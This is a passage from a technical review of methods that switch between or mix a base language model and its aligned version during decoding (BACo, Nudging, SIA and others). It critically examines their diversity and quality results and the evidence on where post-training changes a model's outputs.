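| Nudging | 0.261 | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| BACo, best router | 0.403 | 32.7% | 24.9% | 40.5% |

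Wang and colleagues attribute the aligned model's high Dominance to high sampling temperatures, which produce long, low-quality text that scores well on lexical diversity. This is plausible because a string of unrelated words contains many distinct word sequences. BACo also leads on semantic diversity, which is closer to what someone asking for several answers wants.

But the explanation is incomplete. On Narrative-Discourse, the aligned model also led on the semantic metrics, with 41.2% to BACo's 24.2%. Only settings that score at least as well on quality as the base model at temperature 1 are counted. If nonsense can still reach the frontier despite this requirement, the quality metrics are too lenient, which could also help BACo's less coherent answers.

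Perplexity is biased in the other direction because it is calculated from the aligned model's own predictions, so text that model would not have written scores worse even if it is equally good. In the summer trip example, a reply of "Maine" adds much more to perplexity than "Hawaii". For the request to name a reputed job, the aligned model's ten answers had a perplexity of 1.48 and named only two jobs, data scientist (seven times) and pilot (three times). BACo's answers had a perplexity of 3.69, and the first eight named seven different jobs, including a policeman and a cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant. The higher perplexity here mostly reflects the variety that BACo was meant to add.

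Results differ considerably between datasets. Each cell gives Coverage and then Dominance.

| Method | NoveltyBench | WildChat | Narrative-Discourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.200 / 28.6% | 0.165 / 44.1% | 0.194 / 44.4% |
| Nudging | 0.176 / 7.2% | 0.408 / 13.5% | 0.199 / 8.1% |
| BACo, best router | 0.474 / 39.9% | 0.463 / 38.0% | 0.271 / 20.3% |

BACo's advantage is clearest on NoveltyBench, where prompts are short and ask for things like a die roll, a capital city in Africa or a recommendation. Two answers to such a prompt often differ by only one word. On WildChat, where requests are longer and more complicated, Nudging's Coverage comes within 0.055 of BACo's, although Nudging was designed to improve quality, not variety. On Narrative-Discourse, Nudging has higher Coverage for semantic diversity than BACo (0.194 versus 0.174).

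Most of these experiments used a single pair of models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues repeated the NoveltyBench test with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 pair, the only other model family in that test, and report that BACo again outperformed the baselines. BACo led on both Dominance and Coverage with Llama, but only on Dominance with OLMo 2, where BACo-P-PUNC scored 44.0% and the aligned model 30.5%. Its Coverage of 0.236 was below Nudging's 0.281 and only slightly above the aligned model's 0.209.

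Wang and colleagues' abstract claims a "21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality". This number matches the difference between BACo-P-PUNC's Coverage on NoveltyBench (0.474) and Nudging's average Coverage over all three datasets (0.261). It does not mean that answers became 21.3% more varied or better. Subtracting the same 0.261 from the random router's 0.451 gives the 19.0% that the paper quotes for random switching. If the paper calculated the figures this way, they compare one method on its best dataset with another method on all three. The like-for-like difference is 0.142 over the three datasets. On NoveltyBench alone, the difference from the strongest baseline, the aligned model, is 0.274.

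### Mixing and pooling as alternatives

Wang and colleagues also compared BACo with two simpler ways of using the same pair of models. The response ensemble takes five of its ten answers from each model. The logit ensemble mixes the two models' next-token distributions. On NoveltyBench, the response ensemble had a Dominance of 3.6% and the logit ensemble had 0.0%.

These results are weak evidence of how good pooling or mixing could be, because each ensemble was tested at only one fixed setting. Each therefore has a single point on each graph, while BACo and the single models each have a whole curve. A single point can make up only a small part of a frontier, and it has no area, so neither ensemble has a Coverage score.

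Pooling could trace a curve if the share of answers from the base model varied. Mean reward would move in a straight line from one model's score to the other's. The number of clusters would follow a similar line, or be slightly higher if the two models' answers had few ideas in common. On the pilot figures, this would give a Coverage of about 0.37 or more. BACo averaged 0.454 for semantic diversity on WildChat, but that average includes other metrics, so the comparison is rough. Pooling may therefore achieve much of the area that Coverage measures without combining the models within an answer.

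Ten decent answers are better than five good ones and five bad ones. Coverage can give both pools the same score because it uses average quality. The share of answers above some minimum standard would be a better test of what BACo is supposed to add.

The logit ensemble's score of zero more likely reflects its fixed setting than a weakness of mixing. Sampling from a weighted average of two models' distributions is mathematically the same as picking one model at random, with those weights, and sampling from it. BACo's random router does this at each word, with γ as the adjustable weight, apart from its rules about word boundaries, first tokens and stopping. It reached a Coverage of 0.451. Geometric mixing, the rule behind DeRa, would need a similar test with λ varying from 0 to 1.

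### Two aligned models in place of a base model

BACo would not need a base model if any two different models could produce varied text together. Wang and colleagues tested this possibility on NoveltyBench by pairing the aligned Llama-3-8B with an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They used whichever model gave more varied answers in place of the base model.

This pair had a Coverage of 0.014, compared with 0.474 for the base-aligned pair, and a Dominance of 5.7%, compared with 50.9%. The result supports the idea that the variety comes from the base model and not from switching itself. The gap is partly due to the method. The aligned model alone reached a Coverage of 0.200 because its temperature varied, while the pair's curve came from changing the router's threshold. Changing the threshold has little effect when both models are confident and favour the same answers. Both models also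 came from the same developer and probably behaved similarly, so a pair from different companies might have done better.

The comparison leaves out models partway through post-training. Wang and colleagues suggest that a partly aligned checkpoint could be a better partner than the base model. A supervised fine-tuned model, for example, would already be able to answer questions, but in the Think version of Olmo 3, the model had lost most of its variety by that stage.

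### Stories, checkable tasks and a larger model

Diversity is harder to measure in stories, because a single embedding of a long text loses the order of events. For Narrative-Discourse, Wang and colleagues added two measures of structure. Turning-point diversity is the average difference in where five plot points fall, as a fraction of the story's length. If a major setback comes 40% of the way through one story and 60% of the way through another, that plot point contributes 0.2. Arousal diversity compares how emotional intensity changes over the course of each story. A language model scores sentences at regular intervals, the researchers fit a smooth curve to each story's scores, and KL divergence measures how much the curves differ.

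At similar perplexity, BACo's stories varied more than the aligned model's on both measures. This is useful evidence that switching changes more than individual words. But turning-point diversity depends on when events happen, not on what they are, so two stories with the same plot and different pacing would count as diverse.

Tasks with checkable answers make the evaluation less dependent on reward models and perplexity. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can verify, BACo's answers were more varied than the aligned model's at the same level of accuracy. On GSM8K, BACo's solutions were also more varied, and its Pass@10 stayed high, with at least one of ten solutions correct for about 90% of the problems.

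Pass@10 favours methods that add variety, because it counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts is right. A model can score 90% with an average single-attempt accuracy as low as 21%. Wang and colleagues also plotted ordinary accuracy, which is a fairer test for someone who wants one answer. Their diversity scores include wrong solutions as well as right ones. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests on mathematics, part of the lost variety was wrong answers, so some of the variety that BACo restores on GSM8K may also be errors.

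One test measured how similar a model's answers to the same prompt were, following *Artificial Hivemind*, a study of repetition. It used a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. With BACo, 15% of generations fell in the low-similarity range, compared with 8% for min-p, a sampling rule that removes tokens whose probability is too small a fraction of the top token's. So the benefit is not limited to small models. But min-p is only one alternative, and most of BACo's generations were still outside the low-similarity range.

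### What people preferred

For the human study, Wang and colleagues took 20 prompts from NoveltyBench and 20 from WildChat, and compared three answers per prompt from BACo-P-PUNC with three from the aligned model. They adjusted the two methods to similar average rewards (5.847 and 5.933, respectively). Four computer science students rated each answer from 1 to 5, chose the more diverse group of three, and picked the most creative of the six answers.

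| Judgement | NoveltyBench, aligned | NoveltyBench, BACo | WildChat, aligned | WildChat, BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality (1–5) | 2.83 | 4.04 | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| More diverse overall | 21.0% | 79.0% | 36.1% | 63.9% |
| More diverse in format | 25.4% | 74.6% | 26.8% | 73.2% |
| More diverse in content | 22.9% | 77.1% | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| Most creative answer | 20.4% | 79.6% | 38.2% | 61.8% |

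The students agreed closely about quality (their ratings had a correlation of 0.816) but much less about diversity. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.268 for overall diversity, 0.244 for content and 0.166 for format. Given how often they chose BACo, a κ of 0.268 means that two students picked the same group about 70% of the time. Allowing for the overlap between their judgements, the 95% range for the share preferring BACo is about 67% to 91% on NoveltyBench and 50% to 78% on WildChat. The preference on NoveltyBench is therefore secure, but the one on WildChat could be small.

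The aligned model received low ratings because the researchers raised its temperature. At its usual settings, an aligned model earns higher rewards than BACo, so they had to lower its quality to match. In a published example, a 74-year-old woman in Corfu wants an email asking her boyfriend in Munich to visit more often. At temperature 1.45, the aligned model wrote one good email, which scored 4.5, and two that broke down into strings of unrelated words, which scored 2.8 and 3.5. BACo's three emails scored between 4.3 and 4.8.

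This shows that BACo adds variety with less damage than a high temperature does, but not that people prefer it to an ordinary aligned model, which would be less varied but wouldn't produce nonsense. A stricter sampling rule might also have prevented the breakdowns. The instructions mixed the two qualities further, because if one group contained too much gibberish to judge, the students had to choose the other as more diverse.

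The study also shows a weakness in the automatic scores. The reward model scored the two sets of answers almost equally, while people rated BACo's 43% higher on NoveltyBench and 11% higher on WildChat. If the reward model gives too high a score to text that starts well and then collapses, the automatic results probably understate BACo's advantage over an aligned model sampled at a higher temperature.

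### Learning when to switch

BACo's routers are hand-written rules, and Wang and colleagues left trained routers for later work. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* proposes a trained version called Switch Generation, in which the pretrained and aligned models take turns writing segments of an answer. Its developers tried different models for the next segment on a wide range of prompts, recorded how the answers turned out, and trained another language model on those outcomes to choose which model writes next. Their aim is broader than variety, as they argue that alignment can also weaken calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

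A trained switcher can learn where the base model is useful even when the base model's uncertainty doesn't indicate this, but unlike BACo, it needs training data and some measure of a good outcome. BACo and Switch Generation both assume that a base model still has useful abilities after post-training has produced a better model overall, though Switch Generation doesn't test BACo's specific rules. Yang's dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), includes a chapter on BACo, but Yang helped develop the method, so the chapter isn't an independent replication.

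## What the base model's uncertainty shows

Nudging and BACo-P both compare the base model's top-1 probability with a threshold, γ, but use the result in opposite ways. When the probability is below γ, the aligned model writes the next word in Nudging, while the base model writes it in BACo-P. Fei and colleagues report higher accuracy with Nudging, and Wang and colleagues report a better balance of variety and quality with BACo-P. These results suggest that low confidence does not always have the same cause.

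### One answer under both rules

The table shows invented probabilities for three positions in the two models' answer to "suggest a summer trip", with γ = 0.4.

| Position | Base model's top-1 probability | Aligned model's top-1 probability | Nudging | BACo-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word | 0.08 | 0.98 | Aligned | Aligned |
| Destination | 0.15 | 0.90 | Aligned | Base |
| "York" after "New" | 0.97 | 0.995 | Base | Aligned |

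After "New", the choice of model hardly matters because both models give "York" a very high probability. With BACo's usual top-p cut-off of 0.9, "York" is the only token either model can sample.

The two rules produce different answers for the destination. If the aligned model gives "New" the highest probability, Nudging produces New York every time. Under BACo-P, the base model might give "New" a probability of 0.15 and each of 17 other places 0.05. Ten answers would then include about seven different places.

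At the opening word, the methods agree only because BACo always uses the aligned model for the first token. Its threshold alone would select the base model, and the two methods would disagree at all three positions. Wang and colleagues say they took the first-token rule from Nudging. Nudging's published algorithm has no such rule, but its threshold usually has the same effect, because base models tend to be uncertain about how to begin.

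At the same γ, the two methods also take very different shares of the text from each model. At γ = 0, Nudging uses only the base model and BACo-P only the aligned one, and at γ = 1 the reverse is true, apart from BACo's first token. In Fei and colleagues' analysis, only 11% of positions had a top-1 probability below 0.5. If that share held during generation, Nudging at γ = 0.5 would take about one word in nine from the aligned model and the rest from the base model, while BACo-P would do the opposite.

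The reported gains therefore don't contradict each other. Fei and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so their results can't be used to judge variety. Wang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison by using Nudging as a baseline. On NoveltyBench, BACo-P had much higher Coverage than Nudging with Llama 3, but Nudging had higher Coverage than BACo's best router with OLMo 2. These results can't isolate the effect of reversing the switch, because the two methods also use different stopping rules and Nudging had gained little with Llama 3 in Fei and colleagues' own tests.

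### Two causes of low confidence

Wang and colleagues interpret a low top-1 probability as a sign that several continuations are plausible. A base model predicts how a document continues, and many kinds of document could contain the request "Name one reputed job". One of the base model's published answers was "I am a Manager at the Hertz Corporation." Another was a numbered list of 20 occupations, from doorman to taxi driver. The model is uncertain both about which of many good jobs to name and about what kind of text to write, and most of those kinds of text are wrong for a chat assistant.

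The top-1 probability can't distinguish these causes. In the summer trip example, suppose 95% of the base model's probability falls on sensible places where the answer names a destination, but only 30% falls on words that could begin a helpful answer at the opening. The top-1 probability is low at both points, yet sampling from the base model would nearly always work for the destination and usually fail at the opening. So Nudging's rule suits the opening, and BACo-P's suits the destination.

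BACo's answers to the job request contain both kinds of uncertainty. The roughly 20 published answers all begin with "One reputed job is", and most then name a sensible job. Three answers follow that phrase with a colon and a line break. One of these continues with "1. doctor", but the other two turn into web page fragments, including "Click here for more information". The paper doesn't name the router that produced these examples.

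Fei and colleagues' main evidence for using uncertainty as a signal is also consistent with both causes. They found 90% disagreement where the base model's top-1 probability was below 0.1, but this much disagreement would occur even without post-training. At these positions, a token sampled from the base model itself would differ from its most likely token more than 90% of the time. The top three tokens together have a probability below 0.3, so more than 70% of such samples would also fall outside the top three, which is the cut-off for an alignment-related position.

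The disagreement supports Fei and colleagues' view that base models are well calibrated. But a well-calibrated model should be uncertain about a holiday destination, because people choose many different places. Where the base model is uncertain, post-training may have taught the aligned model a convention, or may only have made it favour one of many good options. The words that Nudging inserts are better evidence that conventions matter, since most of them are formatting or transitions.

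### Whether the type of token separates the two causes

If conventions mostly concern layout and connecting words, the type of the next token might indicate which model should generate it. BACo tests this idea with combined routers, which apply the punctuation (PUNC) or function-word (FC) rule before checking the base model's top-1 probability (P) or entropy (H). The table shows results on NoveltyBench, with Dominance calculated only among BACo's routers.

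| Router | Coverage, all metrics | Coverage, semantic | Dominance, all metrics | Dominance, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 0.451 | 0.409 | 21.7% | 17.0% |
| BACo-P | 0.415 | 0.397 | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| BACo-FC | 0.401 | 0.382 | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| BACo-P-FC | 0.421 | 0.406 | 17.6% | 19.2% |
| BACo-H-PUNC | 0.446 | 0.427 | 17.5% | 18.6% |
| BACo-P-PUNC | 0.474 | 0.452 | 31.0% | 31.3% |

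Uncertainty alone did worse than random switching on all four scores.

Wang and colleagues argue that random switching mostly adds superficial variety in wording, citing its 0% Dominance on semantic entropy. This score means that random switching never produced one of the best available trade-offs between semantic entropy and quality, but its answers could still have differed in meaning. Semantic entropy is also only one of the semantic metrics, and averaged over all of them, random switching had twice BACo-P's Dominance.

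Dominance depends on which methods are compared, so the semantic ranking can also reverse. When Wang and colleagues added Nudging, the single models and the other baselines to the comparison, BACo-P scored 7.7% on semantic Dominance and random switching scored 5.9%. Random switching was slightly ahead on semantic Coverage.

Adding the punctuation rule to BACo-P made a larger difference, raising Coverage by 0.062 on the lexical metrics and 0.055 on the semantic ones. One would expect this if uncertainty has two causes and formatting accounts for many of the positions where the base model lacks a convention.

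For example, suppose an answer has one open choice and three formatting positions, and the base model is uncertain at all four. At each formatting position, the base model writes an acceptable token 70% of the time and the aligned model always does. BACo-P lets the base model write all four, so the formatting is intact in only 34% of answers. Random switching with equal odds raises this to 61%, but the base model, whose choices are more varied, then makes the open choice in only half of the answers. A router that gives the aligned model the three formatting positions and the base model the open choice keeps the formatting intact in every answer without losing that variety.

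Random switching also does little damage where the base model is confident. When the top-1 probability is at least 0.9, the top-p cut-off removes every other token, so the base model can't sample a mistake unless its most likely token is wrong. This reduces the benefit of knowing where the base model is uncertain. A looser cut-off would probably hurt random switching more than BACo-P.

The comparison leaves out random switching combined with the punctuation rule. If that router also reached a Coverage of about 0.47, the base model's uncertainty would add nothing once the aligned model controlled the formatting. If it scored well below that, uncertainty would be a useful signal for ordinary words. The existing results also come from one pair of models on one dataset, without error ranges, and BACo-P-PUNC's lead over random switching is only 0.023.

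The function-word rule raised BACo-P's Coverage by only 0.006. One likely reason is that function words can determine content. After "One reputed job is", the word "an" rules out "doctor", and a story that begins with "In" will probably develop differently from one that begins with "Once". Both of BACo's published answers that continue with "that of a" name a data scientist, the aligned model's most common answer.

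Many conventions also can't be identified by token type because they consist of ordinary words, such as the "Great" and "Here" that Nudging often inserts. The punctuation rule doesn't cover these words, and BACo's first-token rule covers them only at the start of a response.

A word's position in the answer also affects uncertainty, so BACo-P-PUNC uses the base model less later in the answer. Wang and colleagues note that this may not suit lists, where the last item should be able to vary as much as the first. They suggest thresholds that change with position.

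### Why the aligned model's confidence is less useful

BACo could use the aligned model's uncertainty instead. Wang and colleagues describe two routers that do this. BACo-P-A chooses the base model when the aligned model's top-1 probability is low, and BACo-H-A does so when the aligned model's entropy is high. They report that these signals are "less distinctive" and the routers less effective, but give no figures.

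The likely reason is that post-training makes the model confident at both open and fixed positions, so its uncertainty is a weaker sign of where variety is possible. In the summer trip example, the base model's top-1 probability is 0.15 at the destination and 0.97 at "York", so almost any threshold separates them. The aligned model's values are 0.90 and 0.995. A threshold of 0.95 would still separate these, but a small change in either probability could put both positions on the same side of it.

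Combining the two models' confidence doesn't solve the problem either. Another proposed router, BACo-PR, divides the base model's top-1 probability by the aligned model's and chooses the base model when the ratio is low. In the example, the ratio is 0.08 at the opening, 0.17 at the destination and 0.97 at "York". Without the first-token rule, any threshold that lets the base model choose the destination would also let it write the opening. The ratio measures how much more confident the aligned model is, but not whether that confidence comes from learning a necessary convention or losing good alternatives.

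The aligned model's probabilities for the base model's candidates could be more informative than the base model's uncertainty. An aligned model may give "Maine" a low probability because it gives "Hawaii" a higher one, but it should give a fragment of an exam paper a far lower probability than "Maine". Fei and colleagues suggest improving Nudging in a related way, by using information from the nudging model as well as the base model's uncertainty.

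### Learning when to switch, or correcting the choice

A learned rule could pick up patterns that a threshold misses. *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (2024) introduced Co-LLM, in which a base model learns when to call on another model. Its developers found this especially useful when a general model could call on expert models in particular fields. Fei and colleagues point out that Co-LLM needs training for each task and pair of models, while Nudging needs none.

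A learned router's behaviour at an open position depends on its training goal. Rewarding a single good answer doesn't favour the base model there, because the aligned model's most likely answer is already good. Rewarding variety requires generating several answers to each prompt, since variety can only be measured across answers. Wang and colleagues give this extra computation as one reason for not training a router. They also argue that the many measures of diversity can conflict, which could make training unstable.

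Even a perfect router can only choose between the distributions that the models provide. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) therefore combines switching with a correction. At each step, a small router model selects one of several specialised models and adds its own logits to the selected model's:

p = softmax[selected model's logits + router's logits]

The paper argues that choosing among fixed experts can't, in general, produce the best possible policy, meaning the best rule for choosing each token. It could do so only under strong assumptions about coverage, roughly that some expert makes a good choice in every situation that could arise. ("Coverage" here is unrelated to BACo's score.)

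In the four-token example from the introduction, the base model gives Hawaii a probability of 0.40 and the unwanted line break 0.10, while the aligned model gives them 0.90 and 0.005. Suppose the goal is to keep the base model's spread of destinations without the line break. Neither model does this alone. To reduce the line break's probability to 0.01, random switching would have to use the aligned model about 95% of the time, which would raise Hawaii's probability to 0.87. A correction could instead lower the line break's logit and leave the odds between the destinations unchanged.

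This argument applies to both Nudging and BACo, but it doesn't show how much either loses in practice. A base model and its aligned version agree at most positions, so the loss may be small except where the base model's options include both good and bad tokens. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* reports better results than earlier methods of switching between models, merging them or fine-tuning one directly. The tests covered mathematics, code and instruction following, with models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. These tests compared answer quality, so they don't show whether the correction would preserve variety.

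Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, apply a correction only at selected positions. Their method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), uses a value model, which predicts how good the finished answer will be if a given token comes next. At a selected position, it changes the base model's probabilities as follows:

p(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(β · V(y))

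Here V(y) is the predicted value of the answer so far with token y added. A larger β makes the correction stronger, whereas in DeRa's formula it had the opposite effect. To save computation, the value model scores only the base model's most likely tokens. At all other positions, the base model generates text without the correction.

Hu and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B to compare several ways of choosing which token positions to correct: at random, near the start of the answer, where the base model's entropy was high, or where its attention reached far back in the text. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 general instructions as prompts, and scored the answers with a separate reward model. High entropy was the most reliable signal, while choosing early positions was only partly effective. Across the wider experiments, correcting 20–80% of tokens gave the best trade-offs between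 reward and efficiency.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, choosing positions by the base model's uncertainty worked better than choosing them at random, but in BACo's tests it did not. This difference makes sense if base models often need guidance where they are uncertain. Hu and colleagues add guidance at those positions, as Nudging does, while BACo-P lets the base model write them without help. Hu and colleagues' comparison used small models. It measured reward rather than variety, so it supports Nudging's rule for improving quality but doesn't test BACo's aim.

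SIA could also preserve variety better than Nudging, because it changes the odds between the base model's own candidates, while Nudging replaces the base model's choice. SIA can therefore make a bad format less likely without changing the relative odds of equally valued answers. In the four-token example, if every destination has a value of 2, the line break has a value of 0 and β is 1, the line break's probability falls from 0.10 to about 0.015. Hawaii, Maine and Utah rise to 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, keeping their original proportions.

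This works only if the value model gives equally good options similar values. If it rated Hawaii one point higher than the others, Hawaii's odds relative to each of them would rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, and by more at a larger β. A value model trained on a reward model's scores could bring back the preferences that made aligned models repetitive.

Predicting values for unfinished answers is difficult. Earlier methods trained the value model to predict the final reward at every token, and Hu and colleagues found that its predictions became almost uniform after the first few positions. They required only the average prediction over an answer to match the reward, so predictions could differ between tokens. Applying the correction at every position raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on general instructions from 1.81 to 5.53 with this training method, and to 3.13 with the earlier one.

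### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A fair test would compare three versions that let the base model write where it is uncertain, let the aligned model write there, or switch between the models at random. All three would use the same base and aligned models, the same sampling settings, and the same rules for first tokens, word boundaries and stopping. Researchers would run each version with and without the punctuation rule. They would also need to match the versions by the share of words from the base model, because the same γ gives Nudging and BACo-P very different shares.

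The main score should be the number of different acceptable answers among ten, alongside the share of answers that are acceptable. Asking for an African capital is a useful test because there are dozens of correct answers and a program can check them. Longer tasks, such as writing emails and stories, would need human judges.

A second test could take 20 possible next words from the base model at each uncertain position and have the aligned model finish the answer from each. If most of the finished answers were good and different from one another, the position was an open choice. If most were bad, the base model lacked a convention there. Researchers could then check how well top-1 probability, entropy, token type and the aligned model's probabilities predict which kind a position is.

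BACo-P's rule should produce more acceptable variety if most uncertain positions are open choices, and Nudging's rule should do better if most of them lack a convention. If both kinds of position are common, as the router results suggest, neither rule is likely to beat random switching by much without another signal to distinguish the two kinds.

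## Whether post-training effects sit in tokens, distributions or layers

Switching assumes that the choice of model matters at only some positions, while mixing assumes that the two models' probabilities differ usefully at every position. A third possibility is that the effects of post-training sit in particular layers. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, before it computes the logits. If only some layers cause the loss of variety, a developer could restore the base model's weights in those layers and keep the rest of the aligned model.

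| View | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Few positions | Inserting a few of the aligned model's tokens into the base model's text reproduces most of what post-training achieved |
| Whole distribution | Small differences at many positions add up, so a few insertions recover only part of the effect |
| Particular layers | Returning some layers to base weights removes some effects of post-training and leaves others |

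These views can all be partly right because they concern different things. Every layer contributes to the logits at every position, so a change confined to six layers can still affect the whole text.

Discussions of superficial alignment also tend to conflate three claims: that post-training changes few positions, that it changes only style, and that its changes are easy to reverse. Replacing "add" with "multiply" in a solution changes the substance with a single token, whereas a warmer tone is purely stylistic but can affect every sentence. Even a change at every position is easy to reverse if the base model is public, but changes at only ten positions are hard to reverse if nobody knows where they are.

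### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much alignment narrows a model's choices. Their measure, the branching factor, is the effective number of next tokens a model chooses between at an average step:

B = exp(H/N)

H is the entropy of the model's complete answers to a prompt, and N is their length in tokens. A model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 2, and one that always wrote the same answer would have a factor of 1.

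Computing the exact entropy would require every possible answer, so Yang and colleagues estimated it from 50 answers per prompt, sampled at temperature 1 with a top-p cut-off of 0.9. For short answers, they averaged the entropy across positions. For long ones, they used the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which needs less memory and approaches the average entropy as the text gets longer. A limited sample misses rare continuations, so the estimates are probably too low. The ratio between the estimates for a base model and its aligned version is more reliable than either estimate alone.

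In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the base model's branching factor was typically two to five times the aligned model's. The gap was largest at the start of an answer, where alignment could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. Alignment had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. The reduction was smallest in OLMo 2.

Base and aligned models also both became more predictable as their answers went on, even when the prompt was a string of random tokens. Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both kinds of model, so some of the narrowing comes from a model conditioning on its own text. Alignment lowers the initial branching factor and makes its early fall steeper.

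A low branching factor should make sampling settings matter less, because there are fewer alternatives to sample. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions by raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removing the top-p cut-off. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the Llama-3-70B base model, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for its aligned version. They describe the drop for aligned models as typically below 10%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost a fifth of its accuracy, falling from 63.0% to 50.5%, while its base version lost almost a third.

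The branching factor can't show whether the narrowing is concentrated at a few positions, because it is an average. Suppose a 100-token answer has ten positions with ten equally likely tokens each, and every other token is certain. Its branching factor is 1.26, the same as for an answer with 1.26 effective choices at every position. If post-training cuts those ten positions to two equally likely tokens each, the branching factor falls to 1.07. A small change at all 100 positions could produce the same fall.

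In one published training pipeline, the branching factor on story prompts fell from 4.05 for the base model to 2.17 after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, a loss of about 0.62 nats of entropy per token. If all of that loss came from 10% of the positions, each would have to lose about 6.2 nats, equivalent to going from more than 500 equally likely tokens to one. So much narrowing at so few positions is unlikely, so the drop seems to give some indirect support to the view that post-training affects the whole distribution.

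But each model's score comes from text it generated itself. An aligned model may write in a more predictable style, and the base model might be just as confident when continuing the same text. Changing a few tokens near the start could then lower the entropy at hundreds of later positions without changing how either model would continue a given text.

### What an aligned opening does to a base model

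Yang and colleagues suggest that words such as "Sure" lead a model onto predictable paths that already exist in the base model. To test this, they ran Nudging with Llama-3-70B as the base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the nudging model. Most of the inserted words came early in the answer, and the branching factor dropped as the text continued. They show the drop in a graph but don't state its size.

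This result fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the two models' predictions become more similar after the first few tokens. It is weaker evidence that the opening alone causes the narrowing, because a base model's branching factor falls during an answer anyway. Nudging also keeps inserting words wherever the base model is uncertain, which removes many of the positions that would have kept the score high. A cleaner test would start the base model with five tokens from either an aligned answer or one of its own, then let it write the rest without help.

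Yang and colleagues also argue that a model commits to a path as it writes, so that branching off late in an answer does more harm. They took answers to multiple-choice questions from a distilled reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, cut them at the 25th or 200th token, and sampled new endings. Accuracy dropped in both cases, and by more with the later cut. But if the original answers were ordinary samples, a new ending sampled from the same model with the same settings has the same chance of being right as the old one. The drop must come from how the researchers selected the answers or sampled the endings, so it isn't good evidence that the model commits to a path.

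### Reinforcement learning changes few positions, but not only style

Reasoning training is a better test of the few-positions view because its effect on accuracy is easy to check. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One, SimpleRL, uses GRPO and keeps the model fairly close to its starting point, while the other, DAPO, has no KL penalty and allows larger changes.

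At each position in the trained model's answers, they measured the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, P and Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and at most 0.69 nats. Unlike a comparison of rankings, it captures changes in probability that leave the most likely token the same. In the summer trip example, it is 0.16, above the 0.1 that Meng and colleagues treat as high.

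On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. It was higher on average at the start of an answer and rose again slightly at the end. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions and raised the divergence throughout the answer, so the changes from post-training aren't always sparse.

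Meng and colleagues then swapped tokens between the models. In one direction, the base model generated the answer, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. In the other, the roles were reversed. The table gives results for AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

| Model writing most of the answer | Source of swapped tokens | Swaps per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
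|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

The experiment's design partly determines its end points, because if one model writes wherever the two nearly agree and the other writes everywhere else, the output must closely resemble the second model's. The small number of swaps this took is the informative finding. Accuracy also changed gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, so no single token was responsible for the whole gain.

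Counting the swapped tokens understates their importance. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable, and some meant the same as the tokens they replaced, but together they removed the entire benefit of training. Each substitute changed the text that the model had to continue, which affected the tokens that came later.

These changes must affect more than style, because they tripled the base model's accuracy with SimpleRL and raised it more than fivefold with DAPO. But they mostly favoured tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At high-divergence positions, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model.

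A position counts as alignment-related only if the aligned model's first choice falls outside the base model's top three. Fewer than one in five of the positions that DAPO changed strongly would meet this definition. A study that used only this measure could conclude that reinforcement learning had changed almost nothing, even though swapping tokens at the remaining positions can remove most of its benefit.

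Results are also mixed for routers that rely on the base model's uncertainty. SimpleRL mostly changed positions where the base model was uncertain, as Nudging assumes. DAPO also changed many positions where the base model was confident, which Nudging would leave to the base model. Meng and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the divergence directly, but that requires running the trained model at every position, which Nudging is meant to avoid.

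Meng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning steers a model towards solutions it could already reach. This is a weak sense of "reach", because a model may almost never write a solution even if every token in it is plausible. For example, if the base model gave each of SimpleRL's 38 inserted tokens a probability of 0.5, it would choose all of them by itself about once in 275 billion attempts. Other routes can lead to the right answer, and the base model did solve 8% of the problems. Whether training that makes rare solutions common adds an ability or reveals an existing one depends partly on the definition of ability.

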